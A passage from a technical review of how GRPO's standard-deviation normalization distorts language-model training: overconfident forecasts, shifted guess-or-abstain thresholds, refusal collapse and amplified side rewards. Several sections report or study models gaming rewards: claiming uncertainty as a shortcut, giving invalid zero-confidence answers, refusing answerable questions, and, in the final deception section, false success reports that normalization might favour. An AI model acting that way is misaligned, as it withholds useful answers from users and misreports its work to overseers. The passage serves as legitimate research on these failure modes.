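The first experiment used artificial data with known true probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec assigned 10,000 questions at random to 20 categories. For each category, they drew a probability of "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1, then used it to draw the answers to that category's questions. Their minimal "language model" took a question's category as input and produced one of 99 tokens, which stood for forecasts from 1% to 99%. It had one adjustable parameter for each category-token pair.

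With GRPO, forecasts ended at 1% for categories with a true rate below one half and at 99% for those above it. The other methods learned forecasts close to the true rates. The experiment also tested whether clipping caused the extreme forecasts. One version updated the model once per batch of fresh forecasts, so clipping had no effect. Others made ten updates per batch and clipped the probability ratio at 0.2 or at 0.001, the latter tight enough that clipping would occur often. The table gives the ECE for each version.

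| Method | One update | Ten updates, clip 0.2 | Ten updates, clip 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Clipping made almost no difference, which leaves the division as the cause. The value of 0.239 is also about what complete overconfidence would produce. If true rates are uniform between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 for them is too high by an average of 0.24.

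All the methods had an accuracy of 75%, because accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. Reporting accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence. But the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, since GRPO gave the same 99% forecast to categories with rates of 55% and 95%.

### The gene experiments

The second test used the language model Qwen3-4B and data from a genetic screen in human cells. The screen used CRISPR interference, which lowers the activity of a chosen gene, and recorded how this changed the activity of other genes. The model received the name of the suppressed gene and a list of 15 marker genes that described a pattern of cell activity. It then output the percentage chance, from 1 to 99, that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern.

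Bereket and Leskovec trained on groups of four forecasts for 16 passes through the data. They removed the division by response length from every method, so it cannot explain the overconfidence. The results below are for suppressed genes that did not appear in training.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
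| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

A model that was right 67% of the time and always answered 1% or 99% would have an ECE of about 0.32, so the GRPO-trained model was again close to completely overconfident.

The size of the GRPO model's error depends partly on when training stopped. Its reward on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late checkpoint as the other models to see where its forecasts would settle. The checkpoint with the best validation reward would probably have been less overconfident. Strong effects are rare in the original screen, but the researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes". The low errors of the other three methods therefore apply to the balanced set, and a model trained on such data would probably overestimate the chance of an effect in an ordinary screen.

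### Why the penalty for overconfidence shrinks

All the forecasts in a group concern the same experiment, so they share one outcome. After a "yes", their rewards are the values of $\log f$, and after a "no", the values of $\log(1-f)$. GRPO divides the first kind of group by one standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{yes}}$, and the second by another, $\sigma_{\text{no}}$. If $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the corresponding average rewards, the expected normalized advantage of a forecast is approximately

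$$\frac{c\,(\log f - \mu_{\text{yes}})}{\sigma_{\text{yes}}} + \frac{(1-c)\,(\log(1-f) - \mu_{\text{no}})}{\sigma_{\text{no}}} .$$

This derivation assumes large groups and ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation. Without the two divisors, the expression would peak at the honest forecast, $f = c$.

Suppose the policy's forecasts range from 85% to 95%. The rewards then range from −0.16 to −0.05 if the outcome is "yes" and from −3.00 to −1.90 if it is "no". The second range is ten times as wide, so normalization shrinks reward differences ten times as much in the "no" groups, which are the groups that penalize overconfidence. As the policy becomes more confident, the "no" range grows relative to the "yes" range, and normalization reduces the penalty's weight further.

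Bereket and Leskovec checked this by simulating groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a 70% chance. When the policy spread its forecasts evenly over the scale, the normalized advantages were close to the correct ones. When the forecasts clustered around 70%, normalization gave the higher forecasts advantages that were too high. The error was larger when the forecasts clustered near 100%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, describe the bias as a change in the probability that training rewards most. In the limit of large groups, and ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator, normalization acts as if the odds of a "yes" were

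$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{no}}}{\sigma_{\text{yes}}} .$$

If the policy's forecasts cluster tightly around a value $m$, then $\sigma_{\text{no}}/\sigma_{\text{yes}} \approx m/(1-m)$, by a short calculation that is in neither paper. The effective odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds the policy currently states. For a 70% event and forecasts clustered at 70%, the effective odds are $7/3 \times 7/3 = 49/9$, a probability of 84%. If the forecasts move to 84%, the effective probability rises to 93%, and if they then move to 93%, it rises to 97%. As long as the true chance is above one half, the effective probability is higher than the current forecast, so the forecasts keep rising.

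The same ratio appears with any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, because an honest forecast has the highest expected reward only if the slopes of the two rewards at a forecast $m$ are in the ratio $(1-m)$ to $m$. Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score therefore does not remove the bias. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they calculated advantages from a Brier reward, and suspected that it holds for strictly proper rules in general.

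Groups of two allow an exact check. As the previous section showed, the better answer in a pair gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. The higher forecast scores better if the outcome is "yes", and the lower one scores better if it is "no". The higher forecast's expected advantage is therefore $c - (1-c) = 2c - 1$, which is positive whenever the event is more likely than not. The table compares a forecast of 99% with an honest one of 70%.

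| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 99% | RLOO advantage of 99% | Normalized advantage of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (70% chance) | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.35 | +1 |
| "No" (30% chance) | −1.20 | −4.61 | −3.40 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.78 | +0.40 |

When forecasts are normalized in pairs, the bias exists from the start of training, even if the policy's forecasts are spread evenly across the scale. The highest possible forecast beats any other forecast 70% of the time, so training moves the policy toward it.

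Scoring forecasts against a known probability would avoid the problem, because the forecast nearest the target would always score highest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) approximates the true probabilities with prediction-market prices where it does not use actual outcomes. This approach requires good probability estimates before training begins, and Bereket and Leskovec point out that such estimates may not exist.

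### Replications on world events

Three months before the gene experiments, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues reported the same overconfidence in forecasts of world events (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a Brier reward and groups of four. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%.

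That comparison is weaker evidence than an ECE, because some events are almost certain and warrant extreme forecasts. In one example, however, the GRPO model described an outcome's probability as "almost zero" and then answered exactly 0. Removing the division also caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break into gibberish, and the team added penalties for such text when it trained on a larger set of questions. On 1,265 held-out questions, its final GRPO model without the division had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

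Ye and colleagues ran the most thorough replication. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, as an agent that searches a news archive, reads articles and assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The training set contained 1,028 Polymarket events, and each group had 16 forecasts. The team ran GRPO with and without the division under each of two rewards, and tested the models on 230 later events. The Brier score here sums the squared errors across a question's possible outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2. Lower Brier scores and higher logarithmic scores are better.

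| Reward in training | Division by σ | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, which is better than the normalized run with the logarithmic reward. Accuracy on the most likely outcome did not differ significantly with either reward.

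Part of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. Training with the division produced 121 of these among 3,188 forecasts, and training without it produced three. The differences in score remained significant when Ye's team compared only the cases in which both models gave valid forecasts. The team also separated the Brier score into a term for calibration and a term for how well the forecasts distinguish between events. Most of the worsening was in calibration, and the normalized models were more confident, as in the gene experiments. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

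Ye and colleagues add that normalization can instead flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome. For example, if an event has a 70% chance and the policy's forecasts cluster around 30%, the effective odds are $7/3 \times 3/7 = 1$, so the effective probability is 50%. The training target is then too low, but the forecasts still rise, and once they pass 50% the effective probability exceeds the true one. With only two outcomes, the flattening is therefore a temporary stage on the way to overconfidence. With more outcomes, the formula does not by itself determine where training ends. It also assumes that all the forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but Ye's agents ran their own searches.

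*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) derives a similar weighting by inverse standard deviations for image generators. It links this weighting to overestimated advantages and a greater risk that the model exploits flaws in the reward.

### What other forecasters use

Several other teams have trained forecasters with group-based methods and left out the division. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions answered with a name or a place instead of yes or no. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*,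 Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b with five different rewards.

| Work | Reward | Division by σ | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Brier | Tested both ways | Large errors keep their weight |
| Chandak and colleagues | Correctness plus Brier | No | Steadier updates when rewards vary little |
| Thinking Machines | Brier | No | None given |
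| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Five proper rules | No | Preserves the incentive to be honest |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier or logarithmic | Tested both ways | Preserves the true probability as the target |

Only the two teams that trained models both with and without the division provide evidence about its effect. The other teams showed that forecasters can be trained successfully without it. Mantic's model, for example, improved from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, which put it slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

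Even without the division, different proper scoring rules give different results in practice. In the 2026 experiments by Turtel's team, the ECE was 0.110 before training. After training, it was 0.043 with the logarithmic score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. All these rules reward honesty, but they weight errors differently across the probability scale, which matters when training stops after 200 steps. Each figure comes from a single main run, so the small difference between the logarithmic and Brier scores is not strong evidence for either. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because Brier rewards have a fixed lower limit.

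In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on daily predictions about live events, and calibration improved over successive rounds. This would count against the gene experiments only if the training used the division, and even then calibration could improve for a few rounds before declining. The validation reward in the gene experiments shows why the length of training matters.

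### Confidence in the model's own answers

A related task asks a model to answer a question and state how likely its answer is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the reward

$$z - (q - z)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true chance of being correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, this training gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

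Damani's team also left out dividing by the standard deviation, following the 2025 work by Turtel's team, and suggested that this might help the model learn from extreme errors. They did not report a comparison with the normalized version. We cannot infer from the gene experiments what the division would have done in their setup, where each response has its own answer and verdict. A group with both right and wrong answers has one standard deviation, so normalization rescales the rewards for both by the same factor.

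The original problem returns when every response in a group gives the same answer, because every stated confidence is then scored against the same outcome. If these unanimous answers are right 70% of the time, normalization in groups of two favors the higher confidence, just as it favors the higher forecast of an event. Rewards in unanimous groups also differ only because the stated confidences differ, so their standard deviations tend to be small, and dividing by them amplifies the differences. These conclusions follow from the formula, and testing them directly would require comparing both versions on the same task.

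Overconfidence can also arise without the division. In the experiments by Damani's team, training for correctness alone raised the average ECE on six other sets of questions from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the confidence term reduced it to 0.21. A reward for correctness is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and it does not depend on the stated confidence. The gene experiments rewarded honest probabilities, so they isolate the effect of normalization. They do not show that normalization causes the overconfidence of models trained only for correctness.

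Researchers studying stated confidence have not settled on one formula for the advantage. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a paper on confidence calibration, defines GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) presents group normalization as a benefit because it makes training less sensitive to the scale of rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the normalized version as typical of the field and uses the reward from Damani's team as its example, although that team had removed the division.

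## Training a model to say it does not know

Unlike a forecaster, who reports a probability, a question-answering model often can only answer or decline. If the trainer penalizes wrong answers, the size of the penalty determines how confident a risk-neutral model must be before it answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the penalty's size from the update, in which case the required confidence becomes one half, regardless of the threshold the trainer intended.

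### The guess-or-abstain threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-L$, and an abstention, such as "I don't know", earns 0. If the model's answer would be correct with probability $c$, answering has an expected reward of

$$c - L(1-c) = (1+L)\,c - L ,$$

which is positive when

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

A risk-neutral learner answers above this threshold and abstains below it. The threshold is 0.9 for $L = 9$, 0.5 for $L = 1$ and 0.2 for $L = 0.25$. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

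RLOO keeps the intended threshold because its expected advantages depend only on mean rewards. The expected advantage of answering minus that of abstaining is $(1+L)c - L$, regardless of the group size or how often the policy answers.

### How normalization moves the threshold

With normalized advantages and groups of two, a pair affects the choice between answering and abstaining only if it contains one of each. The better response then gets +1 and the worse one −1, by the sign rule for pairs. A correct answer beats an abstention and a wrong one loses to it, so the expected advantage of answering is

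$$c - (1-c) = 2c - 1 .$$

The threshold is one half and does not depend on the penalty $L$. If one response is a right answer and the other is a wrong answer, their advantages add up to zero and give no net push toward answering.

If a model would answer a question correctly 60% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is $L = 9$, answering has an expected reward of $0.6 - 9 \times 0.4 = -3$. But its expected normalized advantage against an abstention is +0.2, so training encourages the guess. A small penalty produces the opposite error. With $L = 0.25$, an answer that is right 30% of the time has an expected reward of +0.125, but its expected normalized advantage is −0.4, so training discourages it.

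The same thing happens in groups of any size when the policy abstains so often that it answers a question much less than once per group on average. A single answer in a group that otherwise abstains gets $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, so its expected advantage is $(2c-1)\sqrt{G-1}$. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and describe it as GRPO silently replacing every designed penalty with a penalty of one.

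Large groups come closer to the intended threshold if answers and abstentions are both common, because the standard deviation then varies little from group to group. Training encourages an answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold shown in the table. The values for groups of two and eight are original calculations from the formulas.

| Estimator and group | $L = 0.25$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 9$ |
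|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, any group | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Normalized, groups of two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normalized, any size, answers rare | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normalized, groups of eight, half of responses are answers | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Normalized, very large groups, both common | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Because the threshold depends on how often the policy already answers, training can settle on a mixture of answering and abstaining. For the 60% question with $L = 9$ and groups of eight, normalization encourages answering while the policy answers less than about 17% of the time and discourages it above that rate. A policy that could adjust its answer rate on each question separately would end up guessing on about one attempt in six, although each guess loses 3 points on average. Che and colleagues prove that such a stable answer rate exists for questions where the probability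 of a correct answer lies between one half and the intended threshold, and that the rate is proportional to $1/G$. They conclude that the group size, not the penalty, sets how often the model guesses on these questions.

### Tests on language models

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the first sign of the problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted one model that a user could make more or less cautious. For each training question they drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$, so that a risk-neutral model would answer only when its probability of being correct exceeded $t$. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO. The model abstained about equally often at every stated threshold, and it often refused to answer even at $t = 0$, where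 wrong answers carry no penalty. They blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once, not the advantage estimator, and turned to models that state a numerical confidence.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure largely to division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half mathematics and half from HotpotQA, in groups of eight responses. When they repeated the method of Wu's team, most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. If there are two distinct rewards, the normalized advantages depend only on how many responses earned each one. A wrong answer among abstentions therefore gets the same advantage at a threshold of 10% as at 90%, although the penalty is 81 times larger at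 90%.

He and colleagues subtracted the mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% then raised the abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. The method hardly helped on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, where accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training.

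Without the division, a penalty of 9 can dominate the update, so they also multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This limits the influence of questions with strict thresholds. It does not move the thresholds, because it scales every reward for a question by the same positive number.

To isolate the effect of the division, He and colleagues restored it to the finished method. The abstention rates for thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% became nearly identical again. This is the most direct evidence that the estimator, with the reward held fixed, can determine whether a model responds to a stated penalty. But removing the division was not enough by itself. With $b$ fixed at 1 from the start, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds even with mean-centered advantages, apparently because the penalties were too small for it to learn when to abstain.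 They ran each version only once.

Enlarging the groups to 16 responses per question did not fix the original method either, and the abstention rates still largely overlapped. In training on HotpotQA, groups containing a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention soon disappeared, and groups whose responses all received the same reward came to dominate. The theoretical benefit of a large group depends on answers and abstentions both being common, which can stop being true during training.

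Che and colleagues tested the formula more narrowly. They froze a language model and trained only a four-parameter switch between answering and abstaining, with rewards from a bank of answers they had already graded. They used groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were much rarer than one per group, the size of the penalty made no difference to the normalized update, as predicted. The answer rate below which this happened fell by a factor of 3.8 when the group size quadrupled, close to the predicted 4. The test confirms the algebra on real answers. The runs by He's team show that the effect persists when all of a model's parameters are trained.

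### Rewards that pay nothing for abstaining

Most training against an automatic checker includes no reward for abstaining, and the choice of estimator matters much less in that case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models, like students facing hard exam questions, produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain responses.

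A serious objection to blaming normalization for hallucination is that the reward itself can favor guessing. If a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward, there are only two reward levels, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot reverse the direction of a question's average update. Any answer with a positive chance of being right then does better than an abstention under RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO, so switching estimators without changing the reward would still train the model to guess.

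In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing the reward while holding the estimator fixed. They used standard GRPO, including division by the group's standard deviation, to train on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied the model with retrieved documents. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The others gave a separate reward, $a$, for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a risk-neutral learner with probability $c$ of being right answers when $2c - 1 > a$, or equivalently when $c > (1+a)/2$. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

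| Reward for abstaining | Risk-neutral threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, same as a wrong answer | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Changing the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 points. The same pattern appeared across four benchmarks, where wrong answers averaged 47.7% with the right-or-wrong reward and 18.8% with the three-valued one. Every trained version used the same estimator, so the differences come from the reward.

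The table also shows abstention rising steadily with its reward over the last three rows, which would not happen if the division in normalization always reset the threshold to one half. A likely reason is that the untrained model answered more than nine questions in ten, so its abstentions shared groups with both right and wrong answers, and the normalized advantages in such groups still depend partly on the size of the rewards. Che and colleagues add that the distortion did not affect the main version of TruthRL. It penalizes a wrong answer by 1, so its intended threshold is already one half.

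*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the size of the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This study also varied the reward, so its finding is evidence about the effect of rewards.

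The reward for abstaining can also depend on the question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets it to $1 - 2\hat c$, where $\hat c$ is the share of correct responses among those in the group that attempted an answer. Answering earns $2\hat c - 1$ on average, so the threshold stays at one half, but the gap between the average rewards for answering and abstaining doubles. When used directly in GRPO, the new reward also changed the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of right and wrong answers. Compared with TruthRL's reward, it lowered accuracy by 0.76 points and raised a combined measure of the precision and recall of abstentions by 0.15.

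Pan's team therefore normalized the advantages first and added the adjustment to the abstentions afterward. This version abstained better than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets. The team treats the change in the group mean as part of the problem, but subtracting the mean does not distort the expected update, even when the group includes unusual rewards. Only the change in the standard deviation can do that. All the results come from single runs of 20 steps, and differences of less than one point could easily be noise.

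### Refusals after reinforcement learning

Several studies have found that reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. In some cases, standard reinforcement fine-tuning cut models' refusal rate by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, so that refusing was sometimes the right response, restored much of the appropriate refusal with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

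*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at recognizing unanswerable questions than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even in subjects the reasoning models had trained on. Letting the reasoning model s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention either did not improve or got worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and also linked the weakness to reasoning training.

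These comparisons show that reasoning training has a drawback, but they do not identify its cause. A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in training data, reward and often estimator. The right-or-wrong reward is enough to explain the drawback, since it reduced abstention to 0.2% in the controlled experiment by Wei and colleagues. To show that the estimator also contributes, a study would have to train the same model on the same data with and without the division. For ordinary right-or-wrong training, He and colleagues did this and found almost the same accuracy when the model had to answer, 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without, but that comparison does not measure willingness to abstain.

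### Models that stop answering

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model refuse questions it could answer. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation does not prevent this, because it can also happen under RLOO, which does not use that division.

Suppose the model answers with probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a score that training adjusts. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $v$ is

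$$s(1-s)\,\big[(1+L)\,c - L\big] .$$

If the training set contains many questions the model would get wrong, answering loses points on average and $v$ falls. When questions share parameters, $v$ falls for the easy questions too. As $s$ approaches zero, so does the factor $s(1-s)$, and training on the reward can no longer get the model to answer the easy questions again. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect on $v$ contains the same factor, so it fades too.

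The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with RLOO and an intended threshold of 82%. Four fifths of the questions were hard, with the model right 15% to 35% of the time, and one fifth were easy, with the model right at least 90% of the time. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. The model had not lost the knowledge, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer these questions.

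In a control run, Che's team removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. The damage therefore came from the hard questions through shared parameters. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000, and then began to answer many of the easy questions again. During such a collapse, the training curve looks like progress because a model that refuses everything loses no points, which raises the average reward toward zero.

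The training mixture in these experiments was deliberately unfavorable, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. TruthRL reports a related failure in a more ordinary setting. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a fixed rule for checking answers, the model abstained on the vast majority of questions. It gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of all questions, but its score implies that it gave almost no correct ones. A checker that fails to recognize correct answers lowers the expected reward for answering, so abstaining becomes the best policy.

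A model that cannot yet solve a problem gains more reward by abstaining than by trying, even if practice would later let it solve the problem. Two GRPO variants respond to this difficulty. *UCPO* (2026) reports that when GRPO includes a reward for expressing uncertainty, the advantages of uncertain responses can dominate on hard tasks, and the model learns to claim uncertainty as a shortcut. *KARL* (2026) uses the group's own answers to estimate what the model currently knows. To keep the policy from collapsing too early, it splits training into two stages, one for exploring knowledge and one for adjusting abstention.

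A higher abstention rate can thus hide a large loss of useful answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to abstain when retrieved documents do not contain the answer. For the three-billion-parameter Trust-Align model, this training raised the rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align had learned not to use. Even so, the results show why evaluations need to count unnecessary refusals as well as wrong answers.

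### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che's team recommends removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and a program withholds the answer if the confidence is below the user's threshold. Trained this way on the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of questions at the 82% threshold, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that a model would state its confidence equally well in words.

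The combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which adds the negative Brier score of the stated confidence to the reward for correctness, belongs to this family. At an honest confidence of $c$, its expected value is

$$c - c(1-c) = c^2 ,$$

so a better chance of being right always pays. The logarithmic score does not have this property. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately invalid answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

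Damani's team observed this escape on a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration error was 0.00 and its accuracy was zero, which shows that a model can be perfectly calibrated without attempting the task. Switching to the Brier score raised accuracy to 34.4%, with a calibration error of 0.02. Che and colleagues note a weaker version of the problem under the Brier score. The slope of $c^2$ is zero at $c = 0$, so a model with no chance of being right has no initial incentive to improve. They therefore give correctness a weight greater than one.

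He and colleagues compared a model that abstains on request with a confidence-reporting model trained on Damani's reward. At four billion parameters, neither was clearly better. The model that abstained on request fell short of the requested accuracy by less on average, but the confidence-reporting model scored higher overall for its mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At 30 billion parameters, the model that abstained on request did better on both measures. Both methods used mean-centered advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

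### Miscalibration, guessing and deception

A wrong answer by itself reveals little about the model's honesty. A *miscalibrated* model states probabilities that do not match how often it is right. A model *guesses* when it gives an answer that is unlikely to be right and does not say so. *Deliberate deception* requires the model to represent a statement as false or unsupported and to make it in order to mislead someone. Wei's team counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so its figures do not separate these cases.

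The forecasting experiments showed that the estimator can cause miscalibration, because they removed the division without changing the reward. The estimator can also affect guessing, but only when the reward distinguishes a wrong answer from an abstention. In the experiment by He's team, the division made the model insensitive to a penalty that should have made it more cautious.

The argument that normalization could encourage deception is indirect and untested. Whether training reinforces a false statement depends mainly on whether the grader rewards it, and RLOO will reinforce a lie that reliably earns a high score just as GRPO will. Normalization could matter if the trainer relies on rare, severe punishment. A false report of success that usually earns slightly more than an honest one, but occasionally brings a huge penalty, has the same reward pattern as the disaster-prone answer. Normalization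 can therefore favor it even if it scores lower on average. The algebra implies that normalization could weaken such a deterrent, but it does not show that a model would come to intend the deception.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models identify missing information early in their reasoning. A model may therefore notice a gap in a question and still guess an answer. Training that never rewarded abstaining is enough to explain such a guess. Calling it deception would require separate evidence that the model answered in order to mislead.

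## Small side rewards and noise: the agents that stopped doing the task

Trainers often add side rewards to a task's main reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting or a penalty for length, and give them small coefficients so that the main reward dominates. But when all the answers in a group earn the same main reward, only the side rewards differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes their effect as large as that of a difference in the main reward. In one set of experiments, a bonus worth at most a hundredth of the reward for success led agents to stop completing their tasks.

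### How the coefficient cancels

Let answer $i$ earn a main reward $m_i$ and a side reward $s_i$ with coefficient $\lambda$, so that its total reward is $r_i = m_i + \lambda s_i$. If every answer in the group has the same main reward, subtracting the mean removes it and leaves $\lambda(s_i - \bar s)$. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is $\lambda\sigma_s$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the side rewards. The normalized advantage is therefore

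$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s} .$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so a value of 0.001 gives the same update as a value of 1, unless $\lambda\sigma_s$ is about as small as the tiny constant in the denominator. If the advantage were only mean-centered, it would be $\lambda(s_i - \bar s)$, which stays as small as the trainer intended.

If the main rewards do differ, and their standard deviation $\sigma_m$ is much larger than $\lambda\sigma_s$, the normalized advantage is approximately

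$$\frac{m_i - \bar m}{\sigma_m} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_m}\,(s_i - \bar s) ,$$

and the side reward has little influence. The same bonus can thus be negligible in one group and decisive in the next, depending on whether the main reward happens to tie.

Suppose a policy gives eight correct answers to a mathematics question, ranging from 300 to 1,000 tokens in steps of 100. Each answer earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, so the rewards run from 0.997 down to 0.990. Subtracting the mean gives the shortest answer an advantage of +0.0035 and the longest −0.0035. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0023, turns these into +1.53 and −1.53. On a harder question, where half the answers in the group are wrong, a wrong answer has a normalized advantage of −1, so training discourages it less strongly than the longest correct answer here.

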